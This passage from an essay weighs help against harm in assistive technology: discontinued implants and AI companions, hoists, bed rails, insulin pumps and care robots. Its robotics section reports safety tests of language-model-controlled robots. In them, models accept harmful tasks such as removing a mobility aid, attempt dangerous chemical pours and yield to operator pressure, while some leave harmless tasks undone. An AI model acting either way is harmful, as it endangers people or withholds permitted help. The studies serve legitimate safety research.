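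This has fairly modest implications for the claim that help and harm are inseparable. When the help stops, a person may only return to where she started. The extra harm comes from the alternatives she lost while relying on it. The box helps the woman by chiming and leaves her vulnerable because the chart is missing, so a designer or a relative can replace the chart without changing the chime.

### Four cases of withdrawn help

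Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude kind of vision. Fierce Biotech reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had received one. The company began phasing it out in 2019, nearly collapsed financially and then planned to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants. Users could no longer get upgrades or repairs. An *IEEE Spectrum* investigation brought their situation to wide attention. Its opening, which Science Friday carries, describes Barbara Campbell changing trains in a New York subway station when the implant she had used for four years beeped. The patches of light and dark she had been able to see vanished.

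A person whose eye implant fails has been through surgery and must either keep dead electronics in her eye or have another operation to remove them, so she is not simply back where she began. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Anders Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. Goodin's account implies that the company has a good deal of responsibility, but by the time the question arose, Second Sight had little money to meet that responsibility.

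The second maker, Lifeward, was still in business. Michael Straight, a former jockey paralysed in a riding accident, had walked more than half a million steps over ten years in its powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the legs. 404 Media's *Paralyzed Jockey Loses Ability to Walk After Manufacturer Refuses to Fix Battery* gives its price as $100,000. It stopped working in June 2024. According to the Sun Journal, the fault was in a tiny component connecting the battery to the watch that controlled the machine. Lifeward told Straight that it no longer maintained machines more than five years old, and he spent three months pleading for a repair. Exoskeleton Report later wrote that the machine was working again. Straight's is the only case known in this detail, but the five-year limit would have affected anyone with an older machine.

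Replika, an AI companion app with about 2.5 million active users, stayed available, but its companions' behaviour changed. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka tightened age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had responded to sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". Only subscribers had the role-play feature, but some free users also complained that their companion's personality had changed. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

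De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it, and the share mentioning mental-health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this fivefold increase as causal evidence of harm. That overstates the evidence, because the two shares represent only 4 and 63 posts, people in distress are more likely to post, and De Freitas and colleagues say the comparison can't establish cause. The study is still good evidence that some users suffered. Many of the sad posts the researchers read blamed changes in the companion, and 40 out of 100 described losing it altogether.

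The largest of the four cases is probably GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that gave hostile answers after being retrained on insecure code. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in late 2025.

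Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of protest. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they described it as part of their work. Some posts did both. One person who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to demand rights or consent (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This fits Pettit's idea that people resent arbitrary power itself, apart from any harm it does them. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users.

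In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that users asked for better arrangements for retiring models as well as for GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted again over GPT-4o's second removal, partly because they found the newer model cold.

Once people depend on a system, a safeguard that changes it can harm them. In the last two cases, both companies could say that they were making their product safer. Luka acted after a regulator raised concerns about children, and OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance on the model as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

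### Reducing dependence while keeping the help

A remedy could change any one of Goodin's four conditions. Making the helper as weak as the person it helps would usually leave it unable to help, but the other three are easier to change. The person can get the help elsewhere, the helper can lose its freedom to stop at will, or the person can come to need the help less.

A right to repair gives owners and independent workshops access to parts, tools and manuals. Colorado passed such a law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. A similar law for exoskeletons would probably have helped Straight, since his machine needed one small component. It would have done less for people with an Argus II, because repairing one takes rare expertise and sometimes surgery. Manuals are also hard to get from a company that has closed, so a maker could deposit its designs and software with a third party, which would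 release them if support ends. Repair rights don't make a device less helpful, although a bad repair to a machine that holds someone upright could injure them.

Data export helps people switch. EU law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided. This would work well for the home assistant, because another assistant can use the same list of prescriptions. Export is less useful when the user values something the data doesn't contain. One user quoted by Lai said of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Yet when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users recreated their companions on other services. How much export helps therefore depends on what the user thinks they have lost.

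Guaranteed support periods limit the helper's freedom to stop. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, generally requires at least five years of security updates for connected products. It excludes medical devices, and five years would not have covered Straight's ten-year-old machine. A failing company's guarantee also may not be honored unless insurance or money set aside backs it. For AI models, a guarantee could oblige a company to keep running a model it now considers unsafe. A sensible version would allow changes for safety but require notice and help with the transition, which is close to what *Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes for companions.

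OpenAI let some customers use older models for longer than others. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which organisations can keep using selected older models. Programmers could also still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew from the API the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The most recent version left was from November 2024.

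De Freitas and colleagues tested a remedy of this sort. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that an update had made their companion cold, and to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn. The average was 51, compared with 8 for users who imagined an update that changed nothing. Telling users that they could go back to the old companion lowered the average from 51 to 39, which removed a little over a quarter of the added grief. When the update had changed nothing, the same option raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. These are reactions to an imagined event, and real users who got their companion back might have recovered more.

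A backup can be very simple, such as the woman's paper chart, but it can also come late. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes children mourning Moxie, a social robot for ages five to ten, after learning they would lose it. Its maker, Embodied, then released software that let technically capable owners run the robot from their own computers. A backup that didn't require such skill would have served most families better.

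Help can also fade as the person learns. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints written with teachers' guidance, instead of answers, improved practice scores by 127% and largely eliminated the loss in the exam. This is unusually clear evidence that a design can remove the harm of withdrawing help without reducing the help itself. It applies only where people can learn to do without the helper, which excludes a blind person who relies on one in place of sight.

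### Conditions for help without domination

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to state what an AI system must do to help someone without dominating her. They write Q for all the ways of living open to a person, given her resources, abilities and society. Q\* contains the ways of living in Q that keep her above a minimum in basic matters such as health, bodily integrity and relationships. M contains the best lives in Q by her own considered values, v, meaning those that no other available life beats. A prime marks what is open to her after the system has affected her. A permissible interaction has to meet two conditions:

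1. Q\*′ is not empty.
2. For every life b in M, there is a life b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) is at least as good as v(b).

In other words, she must still be able to live above the minimum and, for each of the best lives she could have chosen, have one she would value at least as highly. An interaction that meets these conditions is permissible, but to count as assistance it must also make something better. It can do this by improving her access to the basic capabilities, especially by lifting her above a minimum she could not reach, or by offering a life she values more than one in M while leaving her an equally good substitute for each of the others.

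London and Heidari describe an older man in early cognitive decline who likes to cook. An assistant that plans meals within his budget and checks what is in the cupboard helps him keep living as he wants. A relative might instead install a monitoring system because she values his safety more than his privacy, although he values his privacy more. If he accepts it because he fears she will otherwise stop helping him, she has coerced him. London and Heidari use the term "domination" for having enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get that person to do what one wants, whether or not it fits that person's values.

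They also observe that even an ordinary service becomes high-stakes when someone relies on it for something essential. But their model describes a person's abilities at the time of the interaction, not how they change over a life. The chiming box meets the conditions on the day the woman buys it, but the conditions don't cover the gradual loss of her chart and her neighbour.

Applying the conditions to the day the help ends creates a different problem. A friend who drives the woman to choir practice and then moves to another city may take away one of her best available lives, but he hasn't wronged her. The second condition needs a baseline that accounts for what she was owed and how she would have lived without the help. A designer could apply the condition when the service begins and again to an imagined day when it ends, comparing her options on that day with those she would have had if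 she had never used the service. The box would pass both times with the chart still on the wall.

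## Machines that lift, hold and move people

If the woman becomes too frail to get out of bed, she will need more help than a chart on the wall can give. A person or machine will have to lift her, and any machine strong enough to do that is strong enough to injure her. This is the most literal case of the shared-means claim. The claim is also easier to test here than with knowledge or trust, because force can be measured in newtons (a small apple weighs about one) and researchers have measured how much force causes pain.

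### What a hoist prevents and what it causes

A hoist, or patient lift, uses a motor or a hydraulic pump to raise a person in a sling. Without one, carers have to lift the person themselves. Thomas Waters of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health calculated in *When Is It Safe to Manually Lift a Patient?* (2007) that a carer should lift no more than about 16 kg of a patient's weight, even in good conditions. Lifting a 70 kg patient within this limit takes five carers, but often only two are available.

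*An evaluation of a "best practices" musculoskeletal injury prevention program in nursing homes* (Collins, Wolf and colleagues, 2004) followed six American homes that bought hoists, trained their staff and stopped lifting residents by hand. Compensation claims for injuries from handling residents fell by 61%. The study compared the homes only with their own past, so something else may explain part of the drop. Yassi, Cooper and colleagues (2001) ran *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Prevent Patient Lift and Transfer Injuries of Health Care Workers* at a Winnipeg hospital. Staff with ready access to lifting equipment lifted less by hand and felt less tired and sore, but their injury rate did not fall significantly. Hoists clearly spare carers effort and probably prevent injuries too.

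Hoists reduce the risk of injury to patients and carers when people use them properly, but falls from them have caused head injuries, fractures and deaths, according to *Patient Lifts*, guidance from the FDA, the American medical-device regulator. A search of incident reports for NHS England's *Patient safety alert* (2015) found 15 harmful falls from hoists in four years, one of which was fatal and three of which caused severe injuries. Incident reports miss some falls and don't count the lifts that went well, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per lift.

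A patient can fall from a hoist if, for example, a clip comes loose or the sling is the wrong size. Gravity alone makes a person who drops one metre hit the floor at about 16 km/h. A weaker motor would make the hoist less useful without preventing these falls.

### Spreading 690 newtons

A machine strong enough to lift people can also crush them. A 70 kg person weighs about 690 N, and a hoist must pull upwards with at least that force to lift them. Factory robots that work beside people have to stay far below it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the international standards organisation ISO, gives the maximum force and pressure that these robots should apply to each part of the body. The pressure limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

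The table gives some of the limits for a trapped body part. One megapascal (MPa) is 100 N on every square centimetre.

| Body region | Force limit | Pressure limit | 690 N as a multiple of the force limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 1.1 MPa | 10.6 |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 1.4 MPa | 6.3 |
| Chest | 140 N | 1.2 to 1.7 MPa | 4.9 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 1.6 to 2.1 MPa | 3.3 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 2.2 to 2.5 MPa | 3.1 |

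No region of the body has a force limit above 220 N, which is enough to lift a 22 kg child. A hoist limited to that force would be unlikely to crush anyone, but it could lift almost no adult patients.

A sling solves the problem by spreading the load. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same weight gives very different results:

690 N ÷ 0.3 m² ≈ 2.3 kPa, or 0.0023 MPa (a sling under the back and thighs)

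690 N ÷ 1 cm² ≈ 6.9 MPa (a hard corner)

The corner exerts 3,000 times as much pressure as the sling. Its pressure is about three to six times the limits in the table, while the lowest of those limits is nearly 500 times the sling's pressure. A designer can therefore remove much of the danger by changing the shape of what touches the patient, without stopping the hoist from lifting her.

This calculation makes the sling look slightly safer than it is. Real slings press harder under the thighs than under the back, and a patient who sits in one for hours can develop pressure sores without feeling a painful squeeze. The limits are also based on healthy adults. An 85-year-old with brittle bones might break a rib at forces well below them, so a safe setting depends on the patient's condition.

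According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, ISO incorporated the content of the 2016 specification into its revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The second part of that standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not apply to medical uses or people's healthcare, so for a hoist the limits are a useful comparison but not a legal requirement.

### Speed, soft joints and stopping

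When a machine hits someone, speed matters as well as area. The 2016 specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The peak force is

F = v √(μk)

where v is the speed at which they meet, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two masses (1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot). The specification treats the chest as a mass of 40 kg with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If a moving robot part of 20 kg hits it at half a metre per second, μ is 13.3 kg and the peak force is about 290 N. The specification allows 280 N for a brief knock on the chest, twice the limit for trapping it. Halving the speed halves the force, and so does padding that makes the contact four times softer. How much the robot can lift does not enter the equation.

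Slow movement gives less protection to someone the machine has pinned against a mattress. The current standard distinguishes a clamped body part from one that can move away, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Some hoists deal with clamping by using a motor that can push the lifting arm up with full strength but cannot pull it down. If the bar comes down on a patient's chest, it rests there under its own weight, even if the carer keeps pressing the button to lower it.

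Other machines measure the force at each joint and stop when it exceeds what the movement should need. Designers can also make joints compliant, so they give way when pushed. Gears make a joint harder to push because they multiply the motor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a person pushing on the arm has to overcome 10,000 times the motor's own inertia, but with 10 to 1 only 100 times. Compliant joints also tend to sag or wobble under a heavy load, which is a serious drawback for lifting patients.

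The main standard for robots that help people in daily life is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, physically assist their users or carry people. It requires makers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures such as force limits, and warn of the remaining risks. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It covers commercial service robots as well as personal ones and bases its requirements partly on the conditions of physical contact. Both editions exclude medical robots.

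An emergency stop works well on a lathe because a lathe is harmless once it stops. Stopping a hoist mid-lift can still leave the patient in danger. The hoist has to hold its position without power so that she doesn't fall, but she then hangs in the sling, perhaps short of breath, until someone gets her down. This is why the FDA guide to hoists shows an emergency release among their parts.

The right response depends on whether the person in the hoist has left the bed. Before their weight leaves it, the hoist should stop. Once they are in the air, a carer usually needs to lower them slowly onto whatever safe surface is beneath them. Cutting the power can also be dangerous with two-legged robots, which stay upright by constantly adjusting their joints. Without power, a robot can fall onto the person it was about to hit.

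### Rails and belts

A bed rail, which has no motor, gives a weak person something to grip when she turns over or sits up, and it may keep her from rolling out of bed. It can also kill her if she slides into the gap between the rail and the mattress and her body weight presses her neck against the bar.

The FDA's *Safety Concerns about Bed Rails* lists 901 reports between 1985 and 2013 of patients who became trapped, entangled or strangled in hospital beds, with 531 deaths. Portable rails, which families attach to ordinary beds, were also involved in 300 deaths reported to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission between January 2003 and September 2021, according to Consumer Reports. In 92% of those deaths, the person's head or neck had become stuck.

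A bed rail applies no force of its own that could be limited, but the size of its gaps can be. FDA guidance published in 2006 recommends gaps of less than 120 mm where a head could enter and less than 60 mm at the ends of the rail, where a neck could wedge. A rail that meets these limits still gives the patient something to hold. According to FDA's *Bed Rail Safety*, reports of entrapment fell from 85 in 2005, including 35 deaths, to 16 in 2012, including 5 deaths. The guidance probably contributed to the decline, but hospitals may also have used fewer rails, and reporting habits may have changed.

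Portable rails took longer to improve. CPSC's *Adult Portable Bed Rails* links 18 deaths to the more than 3 million rails covered by recalls and warnings since 2021. It also reports a mandatory standard for new rails. Families can also replace a rail's functions separately. FDA suggests lowering the bed almost to the floor, which makes a fall less dangerous, or hanging a trapeze bar above it for the person to grip.

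A bed rail becomes a physical restraint, like a belt that ties a person to a chair, when staff use it to keep someone in bed and she can't lower it herself. *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* describes a survey of 30 German nursing homes in which 26% of residents were restrained. The share ranged from 4% to 59% between homes, which suggests that local habit matters at least as much as need.

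Staff mostly use restraints to prevent falls. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* reports that 80% of restrained residents in Dutch homes were restrained for this reason. It also cites an observational study by Capezuti and colleagues, who found that restrained residents were no less likely to fall or be injured. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because staff tend to restrain the people they expect to fall.

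Trials of reducing restraint give better evidence. In *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints in Nursing Homes*, Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2012) randomised 36 German homes with 3,771 residents. Half of the homes received training and materials that encouraged staff to stop using restraints. After six months, 22.6% of residents in those homes were restrained, compared with 29.1% in the others. Falls and fractures did not differ significantly. In *Belt Restraint Reduction in Nursing Homes*, Gulpers, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2011) tested a programme in Dutch homes that included staff education, a policy against belts and a supply of alternatives. The programme roughly halved belt use, also without a marked change in falls or injuries, but the study was not randomised.

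These results suggest that restraints gave little protection to the residents whom staff released. They are weaker evidence about the residents who stayed in restraints, because staff probably released the people they were least worried about. Staff training alone may not be enough to reduce the use of restraints. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of the research, found the evidence on such training inconclusive.

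A restraint belt is meant to make a person safer by stopping her from moving on her own. She might fall when she walks, but walking also gets her to the toilet and maintains her muscles. In the homes that used fewer restraints, residents regained some of that freedom without a measurable loss of safety.

### Strong robots and a weak one

Engineers have tried to build robots that lift patients in their arms. In 2009 the Japanese research institute RIKEN and Tokai Rubber Industries presented RIBA, a robot with padded arms and a bear's face that could lift a person of up to 61 kg. Two years later, RIBA-II could lift 80 kg from the floor. ROBEAR followed in 2015. It weighed 140 kg, down from RIBA-II's 230 kg, and had low gear ratios, force sensors in its joints and rubber touch sensors in its arms. These changes made the robot gentler, and it was still designed to lift adults. But ROBEAR stayed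 a research prototype, and a ceiling hoist can do much of the same work with one motor and a sling.

The humanoid robots that companies now offer for homes are meant for housework, not for lifting people. The company 1X said in October 2025 that its NEO robot weighs about 30 kg and can lift about 70 kg, using motors that pull on tendons inside a soft body. A light, soft robot should hit people less hard than a heavier, more rigid one moving at the same speed, but a 30 kg robot could still injure a frail person by falling on them.

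CNBC reported in November 2025 that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, had sued the company. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If his warning was right, slower and lighter arms would address much of the danger, and the robot could still carry laundry.

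PARO, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia, shows what a machine with almost no strength can do. It weighs less than 3 kg, has soft fur, and responds to touch by moving its head and flippers and making noises. It can't walk or grip anything. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomised 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents, to three groups. One group spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, another had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had usual care.

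In video recordings, residents given PARO, a robotic seal, showed more pleasure and less agitation than those given usual care. They also looked at the seal and talked to it more than residents whose seal was switched off. But PARO was not clearly better than the switched-off seal for mood or agitation, and the three groups did not differ on a standard rating scale for agitation. So a nearly harmless machine gave real but modest comfort, much of which a soft toy could also give. Some harm remains possible, such as an infection spread on shared fur. PARO is safe partly because it does so little, and it can't replace a hoist for a resident who can't get out of bed.

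### Harm that takes no strength

Force limits protect people from direct physical injury by a machine, but they don't stop a robot from pushing a walking frame into a corner and leaving the woman who uses it stranded in a chair. The push takes a few newtons, and the robot never touches her. If a language model chooses what the robot does, her safety depends on whether the model recognises the act as harmful.

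Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They asked each one to suppose that a language model controlled a robot with arms, and to fill in a table rating a list of tasks. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft, blackmail and spying, along with ordinary ones such as making coffee. In one version the chatbots rated whether each task was acceptable and how difficult it was, and in the other they rated only difficulty.

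In the 2024 preprint of the study, HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT 8, Google's Gemini 3 and Microsoft's Copilot 1. Removing a person's mobility aid was the only one that all four accepted. Their answers depended heavily on wording. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. When asked only about difficulty, the chatbots rated between 4 and 17 harmful tasks as feasible. Hundt and colleagues also count this as a safety failure, but that seems too strict, since one can think a theft feasible without approving of it.

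Taking away a mobility aid is harder to judge than it looks. A carer may move a walking frame aside so its owner can sit comfortably at the table, and nobody would object if she agreed and could get it back. Hundt and colleagues count it as a failure when a model accepts the instruction to remove the aid, because the instruction does not mention her permission. That is a reasonable standard for a robot, which could easily ask. The researchers call for independent safety certification and warn against letting language models control caregiving robots on their own, according to King's College London's summary, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025).

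The study ran each version only once per chatbot, no robot moved, and newer models have since replaced the four it tested. More recently, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven current models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup. The models refused 73% of the time when users asked for instructions in text. They refused 19% of the time when steering a simulated arm from camera images. Six of the models also controlled a real arm and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

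Poor vision was part of the problem, and two models described a baby doll as some kind of bag. But telling the models what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate in simulation. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still attempted the pour in 18 of those 21. The models also had relevant knowledge that they did not apply when moving an arm. They never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in the 174 runs in which they went ahead with the can, although the same models brought up these dangers in text.

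*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) also measured the downsides of caution. It tested six models on eleven tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. In one, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose or carried out the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered a question in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe cases overall, they had pointed out the hazard first.

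The whole increase came from three models whose developers publish their weights, the internal numbers that anyone can then download and run. OpenAI's two models stayed at or below 10% in every setting and never gave in when the operator insisted. But when they controlled a robot one command at a time, either through text alone or on the simulated arm, one left 20% of the harmless tasks undone and the other 28%. When a dangerous task in these settings could also be done safely, they took the safe route only 16% of the time and otherwise declined or asked a question. Claude Fable 5.2 took the safe route 53% of the time, but on tasks with no safe route it often gave in after the operator reassured it.

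A robot that asks whether it may empty a beaker into the sink delays its owner by a few seconds, so Alt's count of unfinished tasks overstates the lost benefit. It is less clear why OpenAI's models did so well in his tests, since Sun and colleagues found that every model they tried refused less often once it controlled an arm. Alt's robots could speak to the operator and look up what a container held, which may have made it easier for them to stop. Both studies used few tasks, and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

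Some robots run on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements without writing out a plan. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on pairs of tasks that need the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. Training on safe tasks alone made the models better at those tasks and more likely to complete the dangerous ones. This is another example of the shared-means claim, since both tasks in a pair use the same skill.

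The researchers then mixed in examples in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and backs away before doing any damage. The method worked badly when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded alike, because the models had learned surface features of the examples. Bringing a walking frame to a chair and taking it away could easily be that similar.

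## Machines that give drugs automatically

The hormone insulin lowers blood glucose (sugar) whether or not the patient needs it, so nothing can make it safer in the way that a sling makes a strong hoist safer by spreading the patient's weight. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and die without it, but too much can cause seizures, coma and death within hours. The margin between an effective dose and a dangerous one is small and changes during the day, so a dose that treats a woman after lunch could kill her in her sleep.

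Automated insulin delivery systems work day and night without anyone approving each dose, so they are the strongest test of whether a design constraint can remove harm and keep benefit. Researchers have also run dozens of randomised trials of them, and regulators publish reports of their failures.

### From sensor to alarm

Each system has a glucose sensor, a pump that pushes insulin under the skin, and a program called the controller that sets the dose. Every few minutes the system repeats these steps:

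1. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends the reading to the controller.
2. The controller predicts where the glucose level is heading.
3. The controller raises or lowers the steady background flow of insulin, or adds an extra correction dose.
4. A limit reduces or blocks the insulin if glucose is low or heading that way.
5. An alarm sounds if glucose leaves the safe range or a part fails, so that the user can eat sugar, replace the tube or inject insulin by hand.

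The controller has to predict glucose levels because insulin acts slowly. According to *Glucagon enhances subcutaneous insulin absorption*, even the fastest kinds delivered under the skin take 10 to 30 minutes to start working and peak after one to two hours. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so that insulin may still be lowering glucose when the controller receives a low reading.

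Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, works in this way. According to the FDA, its current version raises, lowers or suspends the background flow based on sensor readings and predicted glucose. Users can change its targets. In exercise mode, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, it aims for 140 to 160 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and suspends the background flow if it predicts a level below 80. Like most current systems, Control-IQ is a hybrid, so users still have to tell it about meals.

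### Why the limit has to depend on the patient

This example uses simplified numbers and is not a guide to treatment. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by 50 mg/dL. If she starts at 250, a dose of 2.8 units brings her down to 110, a healthy level. If she starts at 180, the same dose brings her down to 40, and she could lose consciousness.

A fixed limit of 2.8 units allows both doses. To prevent the overdose and keep her at 80 or above even when she starts at 120, the limit would have to be 0.8 units. But when she starts at 250, that dose would bring her down only to 210, a small part of the treatment she needs.

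A better limit changes with her condition:

largest dose = (glucose now − 80) ÷ 50 − units still acting from earlier doses

With no earlier insulin still acting, the two limits compare as follows.

| Glucose now | After 2.8 units with no limit | After the dose a fixed 0.8-unit limit allows | Largest dose under the changing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 110 | 210 | 3.4 units |
| 180 | 40 | 140 | 2.0 units |
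| 120 | fatally low | 80 | 0.8 units |

The changing limit allows the full 2.8 units at 250 and blocks it at 180. The last term in the formula, the insulin still acting, matters as much as the reading. If the woman is at 250 but has two units still acting from an earlier dose, those units alone will lower her glucose by 100, to 150. Another 2.8 units would take it down to 10. The formula allows only 1.4 units, which leaves her at 80.

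Real controllers also have to allow for food, exercise and changes in how strongly her body responds to insulin. But the example shows why limiting the amount of a drug is a poor substitute for limiting its predicted effect.

### Fewer lows without worse control

The simplest state-dependent limit stops the pump when glucose is low. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) tested this limit for three months in the ASPIRE In-Home trial. The trial gave a pump and a sensor to 247 people with type 1 diabetes whose glucose often fell too low at night. For 121 of them, the pump also stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading reached a preset threshold, nearly always 70 mg/dL.

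People whose pumps could stop automatically had 1.5 night-time lows a week, 32% fewer than the 2.2 in the other group. Their overall glucose control did not get measurably worse. The two groups' changes in glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous two or three months, differed by only 0.05 percentage points. Four people, all in the group without automatic stopping, had a severe low that caused a coma or seizure or required medical help.

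The stops did have a downside. After insulin was stopped for a full two hours at night, 26% of glucose readings taken two hours after it resumed were above 200 mg/dL. Bergenstal and colleagues did not know whether people had eaten in the meantime, and meals could explain some of the high readings. Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial and helped analyse it. Even so, the trial is good evidence against the trade-off claim, because the limit was the main difference between the groups.

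Later systems adjust the dose continuously. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues' *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019) compared 112 people using Control-IQ with 56 using a pump and sensor without automatic control. The Control-IQ group's blood glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range, 71% of the time, compared with 59% in the other group. It was below 70 for 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.25%. After adjusting for differences at the start, Brown and colleagues estimated that Control-IQ added 2.6 hours in range and cut 13 minutes below 70 each day.

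Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood glucose, but one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin. The trial tested Control-IQ as a whole, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the system's separate safety module for low glucose.

Later evidence is stronger for overall blood sugar control than for preventing low blood sugar. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with a pump alone, advanced hybrid systems added about 24 percentage points to the time blood sugar stayed in range. They also seemed to cut the time below 70 mg/dL by 3.4 percentage points, but Stahl-Pehe and colleagues rated the certainty of that result as low. The researchers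 also found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials and found that Control-IQ raised time in range by about 12 percentage points but did not significantly change daytime low blood sugar. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a similar result from a trial in children aged two to six. Time in range rose from 57% to 69% with Control-IQ and barely changed with standard care, while time with low blood sugar did not differ significantly. Severe low blood sugar occurred at the same rate in both groups, affecting two of the 68 children using Control-IQ and one of the 34 others.

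These results show that people can get much more benefit from insulin without spending more time in danger from it, though they don't show that automation always reduces low blood sugar. Ordinary users seem to get a similar benefit. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 people, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points while only about 1% of their readings were below 70 mg/dL. That study had no control group and used Tandem's own database.

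### Adding a hormone that raises glucose

These systems improved on crude pumps, so they don't refute the narrower claim that already well-designed systems face a trade-off. When blood glucose is heading too low, even a good insulin-only system can respond only by giving less insulin. According to *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas*, this is often too slow when glucose is falling fast, as it can during exercise.

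Glucagon, another hormone, raises glucose within minutes. The same review describes an exercise test in which people using a system that could give both insulin and glucagon had no low glucose, while people on standard insulin therapy had low glucose 11% of the time.

*Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* (Booijink, de Haan and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-hormone system, which needed no information about meals, with participants' usual treatment. Twenty adolescents were to use each for two weeks, in random order, and the researchers could analyse data from 15. The comparison was fairly demanding because 11 of the 15 already used hybrid systems.

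The typical participant spent 75% of the time in range with the two-hormone system and 61% with their usual treatment. Time below range fell from 2.1% to 0.8%, but this missed the stricter significance threshold that the researchers used because they were testing several outcomes. The system gave about 23% more insulin a day. It could probably do so safely because it could also correct an overdose.

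This is only preliminary evidence that a good system can still reduce harm and increase benefit together. The trial was small, participants wore different sensors in the two periods, and some of the researchers worked for the system's maker. Glucagon caused some nausea and vomiting during the training period. A system that gives more insulin because it has glucagon in reserve could also be more dangerous if the glucagon runs out.

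### When stopping is the danger

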